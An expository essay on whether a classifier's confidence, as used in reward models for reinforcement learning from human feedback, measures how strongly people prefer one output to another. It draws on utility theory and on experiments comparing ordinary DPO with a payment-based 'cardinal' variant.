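# Classifier confidence as a measure of preference strength

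## How a classifier's output becomes a reward

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam. Most classifiers also report a probability between 0 and 1 for each label, called the classifier's confidence. AI developers can train a classifier on human judgments of what is good, or of which of two outputs is better, and then use its score as a reward for training another model. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that received higher rewards.

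A classifier's confidence might measure how strongly people prefer one thing to another, or only how easily the classifier tells two labels apart. If it gives 0.99 to one improvement and 0.6 to another, the first may be the bigger improvement or just the more obvious one. The difference matters when confidence is used as the reward, because a system that has to give up one improvement to get another will be trained to favor the one with the larger reward.

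### From an input to a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a small example with a film review. The classifier measures six features of the text, among them the number of positive words (three in this review) and of negative words (two). It multiplies each feature by a weight, 2.5 for positive words and −5.0 for negative ones, and adds everything up together with a constant. The total comes to 0.833. Totals of this kind can take any value, positive or negative, so the classifier passes them through the logistic function, also known as the sigmoid, to get a number between 0 and 1:

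σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the classifier's confidence that the review is positive is σ(0.833), or 0.70. The raw total z is the logit, which equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the confidence. A neural network computes its logit in a far more complicated way, but the last step, applying σ, is the same. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 takes confidence from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4.6 to 6.9, a slightly larger step, only takes it from 0.99 to 0.999.

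Training sets the weights. The developer supplies examples with known labels y, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

For the review at 0.70, the loss is 0.36 if the true label is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. Each correction to the weights is proportional to p − y, the gap between prediction and label. Suppose the same review appears many times in the training data and four labellers in five call it positive. The upward and downward corrections then cancel at p = 0.8. This is the basic reason to expect confidence to be related to the frequency of a label, though real classifiers often miss that balance.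 The loss doesn't account for how positive the review is, because a rave and a mild recommendation are both labelled 1.

### Scoring one output, or comparing two

A success classifier scores a single output, or a single state of the world, as good or bad. The clearest examples come from robotics. A robot learning to route a cable relies on camera images, and it is hard to write a formula that detects success from an image. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training robots, therefore lets the user train a binary classifier on examples of success and failure. The reward for a state is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the robot has completed the task. Robots trained with the package learned each of its test tasks within about an hour, but a robot can also find states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes.

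*TOPReward* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, instead of a purpose-built classifier. It shows the model a video of the robot at work, asks whether the robot has carried out the instruction, and uses the probability of the answer "True" as the reward. Its developers chose "True" because that word gave the widest difference in average probability between successful and failed attempts. That is a sensible way to choose a detector, but a probability that separates successes from failures does not necessarily measure how good a success is.

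Researchers also use success classifiers to train chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with cross-entropy on a million replies to predict which ones users of Meta's assistant would mark with a heart emoji. They used its score as one of three rewards for a chat model, alongside helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version that gave the heart score the most weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline.

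The helpfulness reward in that system is of a different type, a reward model trained on pairs. Its ancestor is the method of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which they preferred. In some domains people found this easier than giving a numerical mark. The researchers then fitted a neural network that assigns each clip a score r, on the assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, that

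P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The score gap, r_A − r_B, is thus the logit of the probability that a person picks A. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the chance that one player beats the other. They adjusted the model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make occasional mistakes even when one option is much better. The predicted probability therefore cannot rise above 0.95, however large the score gap.

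Fitting the scores means minimising −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the recorded choices. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) accurately describe this as binary classification, since the input is a pair of answers and the label is the one the person chose. For chatbots, the classifier is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Only differences between these numbers are meaningful. Adding ten to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 3 is neither high nor low by itself.

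### What training does with the reward

The model in training is the policy. In general a policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, a probability distribution over possible actions. For a chatbot the situation is the prompt and the action is usually the whole answer, which, as Lambert explains, receives a single reward at the end. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

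Here x is a prompt, y is an answer from the policy, E is the average over both, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and equals the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

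The problem has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). For two answers A and B to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), so how far the policy moves depends on the size of the score gap as well as its sign. With β = 1, if people choose A 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry score gap is 4.6 and the odds rise 99-fold. If they choose A 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 and the odds rise by a factor of 1.2. Halving β changes these factors to about 9,800 and 1.5.

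*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model needs to rank outputs correctly but doesn't need accurate probabilities, and it offers an ordinary classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry on that basis. Correct ranking is enough when a system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the top-scoring one, as Han and colleagues did with four answers at a time. Under the objective with the KL penalty, the size of the rewards also matters, so two reward models that agree on every ranking can still produce quite different policies.

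Graded scores also have the practical advantage of making rewards denser. A sparse reward is a single 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, given at the end, while a dense reward gives graded or step-by-step credit. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with sparse rewards in mathematics, where an automatic checker compares the model's answer with the reference. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Checkers also miss correct answers in an unexpected format. On 250 problems with hard-to-check answers, the strictest checker tested accepted only 10.1% of the correct ones. A reward model with a lenient cut-off accepted 91.7%, but about a third of the answers it accepted were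 wrong.

Tao and colleagues then combined the checker and the reward model. The checker separated right answers from wrong ones, and the reward model graded the answers within each group. On hard-to-check test problems, a small language model scored 66.3 with the combined reward, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone, so the reward model's finer grading helped only when combined with the checker.

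Other designs get a dense reward directly from a success classifier. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which estimate after every token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Learning impartial policies for sequential counterfactual explanations using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a small scale. Their agent edits a person's record, such as a credit applicant's, one feature at a time until a fixed classifier changes its decision, and the edits then help to explain that decision. With the sparse reward, the agent gets nothing positive until the decision changes. With the dense reward, it gets at each step ten times the rise in the classifier's probability since the start, minus a penalty for straying from the original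 record. The dense reward produced more varied edits but needed more of them, 5.35 changes per record against 1.18 on a dataset of incomes, and the sparse reward mostly did better on success rate and closeness to the original. The agent's goal in this task is to change the classifier's probability, so that probability doesn't have to stand for anything else, as a chatbot's reward does.

### A medical error, a spelling mistake and a matter of taste

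*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to an answer. One corrects dangerously wrong medical advice, and the other only fixes an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both cases. A useful third case is a matter of taste, where people divide almost evenly between a formal and a chatty answer to the same question, both accurate. Using 99% as an illustrative figure for the first two cases and 55% for the third, the Bradley-Terry model gives the following.

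| Comparison | Share choosing the more popular answer | Score gap | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical error corrected | 99% | 4.6 | Possibly someone's life |
| Spelling mistake corrected | 99% | 4.6 | A moment's irritation |
| Formal or chatty wording | 55% | 0.2 | Little, for most readers |

If each prompt counts as one win, a medical correction and a spelling correction count equally. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which fixing a medical error has a utility of 100 and each of two minor improvements on other prompts has a utility of 0.2. A model that makes only the medical fix loses by two prompts to one against a model that makes only the minor improvements, even though its total utility is 100 and the other model's is 0.4.

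Ordinary talk of a "strong preference" does not distinguish between three quantities. The first is the probability that the classifier reports. The second is the frequency of the label, which is how often people would choose A over B if the choice were repeated, or how often they would call an output good. The third is the strength of the preference, which is how much more utility A has than B for the person who prefers it.

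A classifier's reported probability can differ from the real frequency, as it does with the heart classifier. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive a heart, but Han and colleagues enriched the training data until hearts made up 10% of it. A classifier that fitted those data perfectly would report about 10% for an ordinary message, roughly a hundred times the real rate. The score was still useful, since its average across ten versions of the chat model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. In the medical and spelling corrections, the gap is instead between frequency and strength of preference. Adjusting the classifier would not close that gap, because 0.99 is the right forecast for both corrections.

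### Four premises

An argument from a classifier's confidence to the strength of a preference, and from there to a usable reward, needs four premises:

1. Confidence matches frequency. Among the comparisons where the classifier reports 0.8, people choose the favoured option about 80% of the time.
2. Frequency tracks strength. People choose one option more consistently when it is better by a larger amount.
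3. The developer applies the right function to the probability. The probability itself, its logarithm and the logit all rank outputs in the same order but space them differently.
4. The preceding premises still hold for the outputs that the policy produces as training changes it.

The same argument applies to a success classifier, which judges single outputs. Here, frequency is the share of people who would call the output good, and strength is how much better the output is than a failure. The premise about strength is almost harmless for some tasks, though seldom for chatbot answers. For example, if a plug is either in its socket or not, and every success is worth the same, then the probability of success fully determines the value of a state.

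The premises also differ in how and when a developer can check them. A developer can use held-out data to test whether the classifier's confidence matches how often people choose an answer, but only if the data contain repeated judgments, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically hold a single comparison for each pair of answers. Testing whether that frequency reflects strength of preference requires a separate measure of how much people care, which a record of choices does not contain. No test before training can fully cover the trained policy's outputs, because the policy has not yet produced them.

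## What it means to prefer one thing strongly

An ordinal preference is a ranking, such as liking answer A better than B, and B better than C. Preference strength is the gap in utility between two answers. Changing the utility numbers while keeping their order preserves the ranking but can change the gaps.

Suppose a person's utilities for three answers are 0, 1 and 3. The step from the worst answer to the middle one is worth 1, and the step from the middle one to the best is worth 2. Taking square roots gives 0, 1 and 1.73, which keeps the ranking but makes the lower step larger than the upper one. Any increasing transformation preserves the ranking, and economists call utility ordinal when the numbers represent only the ranking. Utility is cardinal when the only permitted changes are multiplying every number by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each. Doubling the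 utilities and adding five gives 5, 7 and 11, and the upper step is still twice the lower one.

A ranking contains a little information about strength. If A is above B and B is above C, the gap between A and C must be at least as large as the gap between A and B, which lies inside it. Baccelli (2024), in *Ordinal utility differences*, works out when this reasoning applies. It can't determine which gap is larger when the gaps sit end to end, such as A over B and B over C, or when they partly overlap. Among the 24 ways of ranking four options, it leaves the comparison of two given gaps undecided in a third. Separate rankings for separate prompts are even less informative, because they don't rank a medical answer against an answer about something else.

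### Choices between gambles

Economists have long used gambles to measure how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Take three answers to a medical question. A is correct and well written, B is correct but has a spelling mistake, and C is dangerously wrong. An experimenter offers a person either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose the person is indifferent when p is 0.998. Setting the utility of C at 0 and of A at 100 gives

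u(B) = 0.998 × 100 + 0.002 × 0 = 99.8

The spelling mistake accounts for a gap of 0.2 and the dangerous error for a gap of 99.8, about 500 times as large. Someone else with the same ranking might be indifferent at p = 0.6, which would make the gaps 40 and 60. The endpoints 0 and 100 are arbitrary, but changing them would not change the ratio between the gaps.

Gambles can also compare two gaps that have no option in common. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, describe a pair of gambles on an event that the person thinks exactly as likely as not, such as a coin toss. Applied to the two corrections, one gamble gives the correct medical answer on heads and a misspelled answer to another question on tails. The alternative gives the dangerous medical answer on heads and the properly spelled answer on tails. A person who maximises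 expected utility prefers the gamble with the correct medical answer when

½u(correct) + ½u(misspelled) > ½u(dangerous) + ½u(well spelled)

which rearranges to

u(correct) − u(dangerous) > u(well spelled) − u(misspelled)

So a single choice shows which correction is worth more.

Many economists in the first half of the twentieth century held that choices could not show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, describe this doctrine, ordinalism, as three claims: utility merely represents preferences, preferences merely rank options, and choices merely inform an observer about the ranking. Someone who takes coffee when tea is also on offer shows which they prefer, but not by how much. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that only introspection, or asking people about their experiences, could support comparisons of intensity.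 Gambles seem to answer this objection, because two people who rank the same options identically can choose different gambles if they differ in how strongly they prefer one option to the next.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made a well-known rejoinder in 1957. A person who insists on p = 0.998 may find the dangerous error 500 times worse than the spelling mistake, or may dislike taking risks. The conditions behind expected utility concern only how people rank gambles, so reading the resulting differences in utility as strengths of preference requires a further assumption. Baccelli and Mongin accept this rejoinder.

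Evidence can partly settle whether the further assumption is reasonable. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, asked 47 French economics students about sums of money and compared their answers to gambles with their direct judgments of preference strength. For each student, they found the sum t that made a one-in-three chance of t, with 1,000 francs otherwise, as attractive as a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs, with 2,000 otherwise. The average was 8,048 francs. They then repeated the question with each student's t in place of the 5,000, for six steps in all. Each step makes up for the same loss of 1,000 francs, so the steps should be equal in utility. They also asked the students, without gambles, for sums that rose in steps of equal strength of preference. The scale from gambles ended at 26,810 francs on average and the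 scale from direct judgments at 30,161. The direct judgments were higher at every point where the two could differ, but never by a statistically significant amount. With 47 students, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Plain expected utility did worse. On average, 34 of the students valued a two-in-three chance of the top sum, with 5,000 francs otherwise, the same as 13,329 francs for certain. Under expected utility, that amount would be two-thirds of the way up the utility scale, but the six-step gambles put the two-thirds point at about 18,000 francs. The conflict disappears if people treat a probability of 2/3 as though it were 0.51, the average found in earlier studies of prospect theory, a model of choice in which people weight probabilities unevenly. A similar correction matters in the medical example. If the person treats a 0.2% risk as though it were 1%, the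 gaps are 1 and 99, and the dangerous error is about 100 times worse than the spelling mistake instead of 500.

### Swaps, payments and ratings

Suppes and Winet also proposed measures that involve no risk. They imagine a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of about the same price. An experimenter gives her a toaster and a floor waxer, and she must trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, then for her the waffle iron improves on the toaster by at least as much as the blender improves on the waxer. A series of such offers can compare the gap in preference between any two appliances with the gap between any other two. Suppes and Winet list eleven conditions on these comparisons, including that adjoining gaps add up consistently and that an option exists halfway between any two others. When all eleven hold, the comparisons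 determine a utility function u up to a change of the form au + b.

This method assumes that the appliances neither complement nor replace each other, but a waffle iron may be worth less to someone who still has a toaster. The assumption is easier to accept for unrelated prompts. A developer could show a person flawed answers to two such prompts and offer to correct only one. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that swaps are a better answer to the ordinalists than gambles, because swaps are real choices and the conditions on them are directly about strength of preference. They criticise the 1955 version for treating a step up and a step down as equivalent, a flaw that later versions removed. The method has little experimental record. Ten years after proposing it, Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried it.

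In *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, Wakker (1984) gets a similar comparison from ordinary bets, such as bets on a horse race. Suppose one bet pays $20 if a certain horse wins and another pays $10, but the second pays more if other horses win, and a person picks the first. The experimenter then raises the $20 to $120 and the $10 to $110, changing nothing else. If the person now switches, the advantage of $20 over $10 must have counted for more than the advantage of $120 over $110. The person only ever chooses between two bets, but the two choices together show which advantage counts for more.

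Willingness to pay is a quicker way to compare preference strengths. In Suppes and Winet's version, the gap between two options is at least as large as the gap between two others if a person would pay at least as much to move from the worse option to the better one. This assumes only that people pay more for larger improvements. A developer who uses the payments themselves as utility differences must also assume that an improvement is worth twice as much if a person would pay twice as much for it.

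Ratings are simpler still. *Beyond choice*, a study in experimental economics, develops an instrument for asking people directly how strong a preference is. Suppes and Winet saw "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection" in fields such as welfare economics. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Raters may also space the points differently. Researchers have also looked for indirect signs of strength, such as how consistently people choose an option and how quickly they respond, but Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) warn in *ResponseRank* that response times and agreement between raters are often noisy.

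### When a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished answers to one prompt, but not to choose between uncertain outcomes. Training often involves such choices even on a single prompt, because a policy gives each answer only a probability. Suppose one policy always writes answer B, with the spelling mistake, and another writes the perfect answer A 99% of the time and the dangerous answer C the other 1%. The two people rank the three answers identically, but they differ on which policy is better. For the person with utilities of 100, 99.8 and 0, the cautious policy is better, with an expected utility of 99.8 against 99. For the person whose gaps were 40 and 60, the risky policy is much better, with an expected utility of 99 against 60.

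Gaps also matter when training improves the response to one prompt but worsens the response to another. To see how common this is, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that trains a policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. The training was trading some prompts off against others with no information about which mattered more.

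### Why rankings cannot identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model if its only data are choices between answers to the same prompt. The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Model 1 answers a medical question better, and model 2 writes a better poem. One developer cares far more about the medical question and so prefers model 1, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. They agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they would produce the same dataset. An algorithm given that dataset must return the same result for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, because the developers would agree on those as well.

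The theorem treats each recorded choice as a fixed fact about which answer is better, so it does not rule out recovering preference strength from how often people's choices vary. Whitfill and Slocum criticise that idea on separate grounds. The theorem also does not show that choices in general are uninformative. The developers would give different responses if they chose between the two whole models, or said which of two flawed answers they would rather have corrected. Standard preference datasets lack this kind of comparison across prompts.

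Whitfill and Slocum also show what a reward has to capture. If a developer's preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent (the standard conditions for expected utility), then the value of a model π is

Σ_x Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y)

where x ranges over prompts and y over answers. The same preferences allow r(x, y) to be replaced only by a·r(x, y) + b(x), with a positive. The constant b can be different for every prompt, since it moves all the answers to that prompt up or down together. The multiplier a has to be the same everywhere. Doubling the rewards on poems alone would leave every ranking intact but change how many poems are worth one medical correction.

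A theorem that the best model cannot always be found does not show how bad the chosen one might be. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) addresses this with an example in which a model cannot tell three requests apart and so must use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below fit that example.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
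| Request 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Points from rankings | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The last row gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. This voting rule is the Borda count, and earlier work showed that standard training on human preferences is equivalent to it. The Borda count selects A, although C is better overall. C never comes first, but it is nearly as good as the winner on every request, and the rankings do not record how small the difference is.

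The paper's general theorem covers any algorithm that uses only rankings, even with unlimited, error-free data. For any starting model, there is some set of utilities on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has learned. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that training only directs requests to existing strategies. The paper also cites a more encouraging result from voting theory. Asking about the size of preferences can keep the shortfall within a constant factor, and the number of questions needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

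Zhao and colleagues suspect that careful reasoning is often a strategy like C. They took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and paired two correct answers to each, one that included checks or corrections of its own working and one that did not. A language model judge preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases, which is sensible when both answers are right. But on other questions, the direct approach gives a wrong answer where checking would have caught the mistake.

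### Twenty-five thousand stated payments

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people what an improvement is worth. Their labellers saw two answers to a prompt, chose the better one and stated the most they would pay to get it in place of the worse one. If w is the payment for moving from answer y to answer y′, the reward model is fitted by minimising

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

A payment of 5 therefore requires a score gap five times as large as a payment of 1. The paper proves that maximising this reward always selects the most preferred model if the payments cover every pair of answers and match true utility differences.

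Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, provided more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from Anthropic and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They reported that stating a payment took only 6–10% longer than just choosing a response. The individual values look reasonable. One labeller gave 6.34 for an explanation of common data structures over a response that was only a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" over an accurate but chattier one.

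Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the payments contained a consistent signal by training one model on them and another on the choices alone, then comparing both models' predictions with payments held back from training. The model trained on payments had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. This is good evidence that the payments are not pure noise, but it is less decisive than it sounds, because only one model had learned from payments and squared error penalises predictions that are too spread out, even when they rank the improvements well. The comparison also does not show that the payments measure preference strength correctly, since it used the payments themselves as the standard of accuracy.

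The paper also cites the fact that the payments are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. The inference is weak because the model's logistic assumption is about the chance of choosing each option in a pair, not about how the gaps are distributed across different pairs.

The payments in the study were hypothetical. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons of hypothetical and actual payments from 50 papers. The hypothetical amounts were 3.2 times the actual ones on average, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8, and a pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.79. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor would leave the trade-offs unchanged, but people may exaggerate more for some kinds of improvement than for others. Labellers were also judging mostly other people's conversations, and a person with no symptoms may put a different price on correct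 medical advice than the patient who asked for it.

Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. But a dollar is worth different amounts to different people. A wealthy labeller might offer $10 for a correction that a poorer one cares about just as much but would pay only $1 for. They therefore divide each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that rewards can be multiplied by a constant, but this holds only if the same constant applies to all prompts. The five labellers judged separate sets of examples, so using a different divisor for each labeller can change the trade-offs between those sets. The adjustment is right only if the labellers' payments differ in spread because they value money differently, and not because some of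 them care more or saw more important cases.

The dataset also mixes two scales. Labellers stated some values as amounts of money and others relative to a reference improvement set at 1. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set of shared examples. They received bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess the usual answer instead of reporting their own.

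### Training on the payments

In their most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which whole model was better. The labeller also chose an answer and stated a payment for each prompt. The researchers then used either the choices or the payments to set the mixture of the two models, and counted a success when the labeller's preferred model received the greater weight. DPO, using the choices, succeeded in 83.29% of 401 cases. The version that used payments, cardinal DPO, succeeded in 90.27%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the success rates were 33.33% and 91.67%. (They add up to more than 100% because either selection counts as correct when a labeller is indifferent.)

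This is the best evidence in the paper that stated payments carry information about trade-offs, because the labellers' overall verdicts provide a separate check. But the same labeller supplied both the payments and the verdict, so the check measures each person's consistency. The size of the advantage is also somewhat uncertain, because this design was one of several piloted and was expanded after it gave promising results. The choices alone did fairly well too, since the model that wins on more prompts is usually the preferred one.

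The second experiment simulated a person's preferences by using a reward model to score a large set of answer pairs. The labels for DPO recorded only which answer scored higher, while those for cardinal DPO recorded the exact difference. Each method trained a language model with 7 billion parameters. Cardinal DPO improved mean reward over the untrained model by 50% more than DPO did, and after 2,000 steps it had passed the level DPO reached after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences. These results show how valuable perfect information about preference strength would be, but not how well human payments would work, because the labels had no errors and the same reward model scored the final answers.

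For the last experiment, the researchers repeated the training with the real payments. The first five rows below show the share of held-out pairs on which each trained model favoured the labeller's preferred answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the importance weights and sorted the pairs into substance and style.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
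| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO gained a little on substance and lost more on style, with almost no change in the unweighted total, as one would expect if payments shifted training towards important improvements. But random guessing would score 50% on the first five measures, and both methods fell below that on substance. The results also depended heavily on β, the weight that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The table uses β = 0.1. At 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, against 50% for DPO, and at 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time.

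Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4. Cardinal DPO's win rate was 2.1 percentage points higher than DPO's, a relative gain of about 55%, but it still lost the great majority of comparisons. The paper reports no margins of error for these training runs. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning, with DPO slightly ahead on one and cardinal DPO slightly ahead on two.

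## Whether choice frequency measures strength

Even a perfect classifier measures only how often people choose one answer over another. Treating that frequency as a measure of strength requires the second premise, that people choose an option more consistently when it is better by a larger amount. To examine this premise by itself, suppose a developer knows exactly how often one person picks each option when facing the same choices repeatedly. If this person picks A over B 90% of the time and C over D only 60% of the time, the premise implies that A is better than B by a larger amount than C is better than D. Psychologists have drawn inferences of this kind since the nineteenth century, first about sensations and later about preferences.

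### From noticeable differences to utility

In 1860 Gustav Fechner set out to measure sensations, such as how heavy a weight feels. An experimenter can't observe the feeling but can count how often a person correctly picks the heavier of two weights. If someone is right 75% of the time both when comparing 100 grams with 104 and when comparing 200 grams with 208, Fechner's approach treats the two differences as feeling equally large, although the second is twice the first in grams. Adding up many such steps gives a scale of felt heaviness.

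Louis Leon Thurstone proposed an explanation for the errors in 1927. The same weight feels slightly heavier or lighter on different occasions, and a person picks whichever feels heavier at the moment. For preferences, each option has a utility plus an error that changes from one occasion to the next. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and s is the typical size of the error in a comparison. A large gap in utility produces a high frequency because few errors are big enough to reverse it.

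Duncan Luce derived a similar model in 1959 from a different assumption. He gave each option a positive value v and assumed that people choose options in proportion to their values, so that P(A over B) = v_A/(v_A + v_B). If A has a value of 3 and B has a value of 1, people choose A 75% of the time. Writing v as e^r gives the Bradley-Terry formula, so the gap between a reward model's scores for two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their Luce values.

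Both models link frequency to strength by assuming that errors have the same distribution in every comparison, so only the utility gap can affect the frequency. Economists call such models Fechnerian.

### The quadruple condition

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, asked a more general question: when do a person's choice frequencies fit any utility scale at all? Write P(a, b) for the frequency with which the person chooses a over b. Davidson, a philosopher, and Marschak, an economist, count u as a utility function if, for any four options,

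P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

This definition does not mention a normal or logistic curve. It requires only that higher frequencies go with larger gaps. Such a scale can exist only if the frequencies meet the quadruple condition:

if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). So if choice frequency measures strength, a person who picks a over b 80% of the time and c over d 60% of the time must pick a over c at least as often as b over d.

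Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, proved that the condition is also sufficient when the options are varied enough. Davidson and Marschak set out two further requirements. First, if A is chosen over C more often than some given frequency, and B is chosen over C less often, then some option must be chosen over C with exactly that frequency. Second, the frequencies must change continuously. A cardinal utility function then exists, without gambles or payments, which is one reason Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend choice-based cardinal utility against the ordinalists.

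The theorem gives a consistent scale based on choice frequencies, but it does not show that distances on that scale match how much a person cares. Debreu's later paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* uses a single mathematical result to obtain cardinal utility from gambles, from variable choices and from options made up of independent parts. The three resulting scales may still disagree for a given person.

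Davidson and Marschak give a stronger condition under which the scale from frequencies agrees with the scale from gambles. It implies that P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when the person chooses a coin toss between a and d over a coin toss between b and c at least half the time. In the case of the medical and spelling corrections, suppose a is the correct medical answer, b the dangerous one, c the properly spelled answer to another question and d the misspelled one. If the person picks the better answer 99% of the time in both cases, the condition requires them to be indifferent between two gambles in Suppes and Winet's method. The first gives either the correct medical answer or the misspelled answer, and the second gives either the dangerous answer or the properly spelled one. Almost anyone would take the first gamble, and for them the two scales conflict and the scale from gambles reflects what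 is at stake, while the scale from frequencies does not.

### Counting in steps of 75%

Even where a frequency scale exists, a developer has to convert frequencies into distances. Suppose a person picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each gap is ln 3, or 1.10, so the gap between A and C is 2.20 and the model predicts that the person picks A over C 90% of the time. Under Thurstone's model, each gap is 0.674s, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between two options' perceived values, so the gap between A and C is 1.349s and the predicted frequency is 91%.

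An experimenter would need roughly 5,000 repetitions to reliably tell a choice frequency of 90% from one of 91%. Yet the two models assign considerably different strengths to near-unanimous choices. The table lists each model's strengths by choice frequency, scaled so that a 75% choice has a strength of 1.

| Choice frequency | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
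| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 8.4 | 5.5 |

In principle, an experimenter could use the choices themselves to determine which column is right. The experimenter would take two options, one chosen over the other 99.9% of the time, look for a chain of intermediate options in which each is chosen over the next 75% of the time, and count the steps. Debreu's conditions fix the scale this way, without assuming a curve. Preference datasets for chatbots rarely contain such chains.

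High frequencies are also hard to estimate. In 1,000 repetitions, a frequency of 99.9% means one reversal. A second reversal would lower the estimate to 99.8% and the Bradley-Terry gap from 6.9 to 6.2. With no reversals, the estimated gap would be infinite under either model.

### Obvious improvements and difficult comparisons

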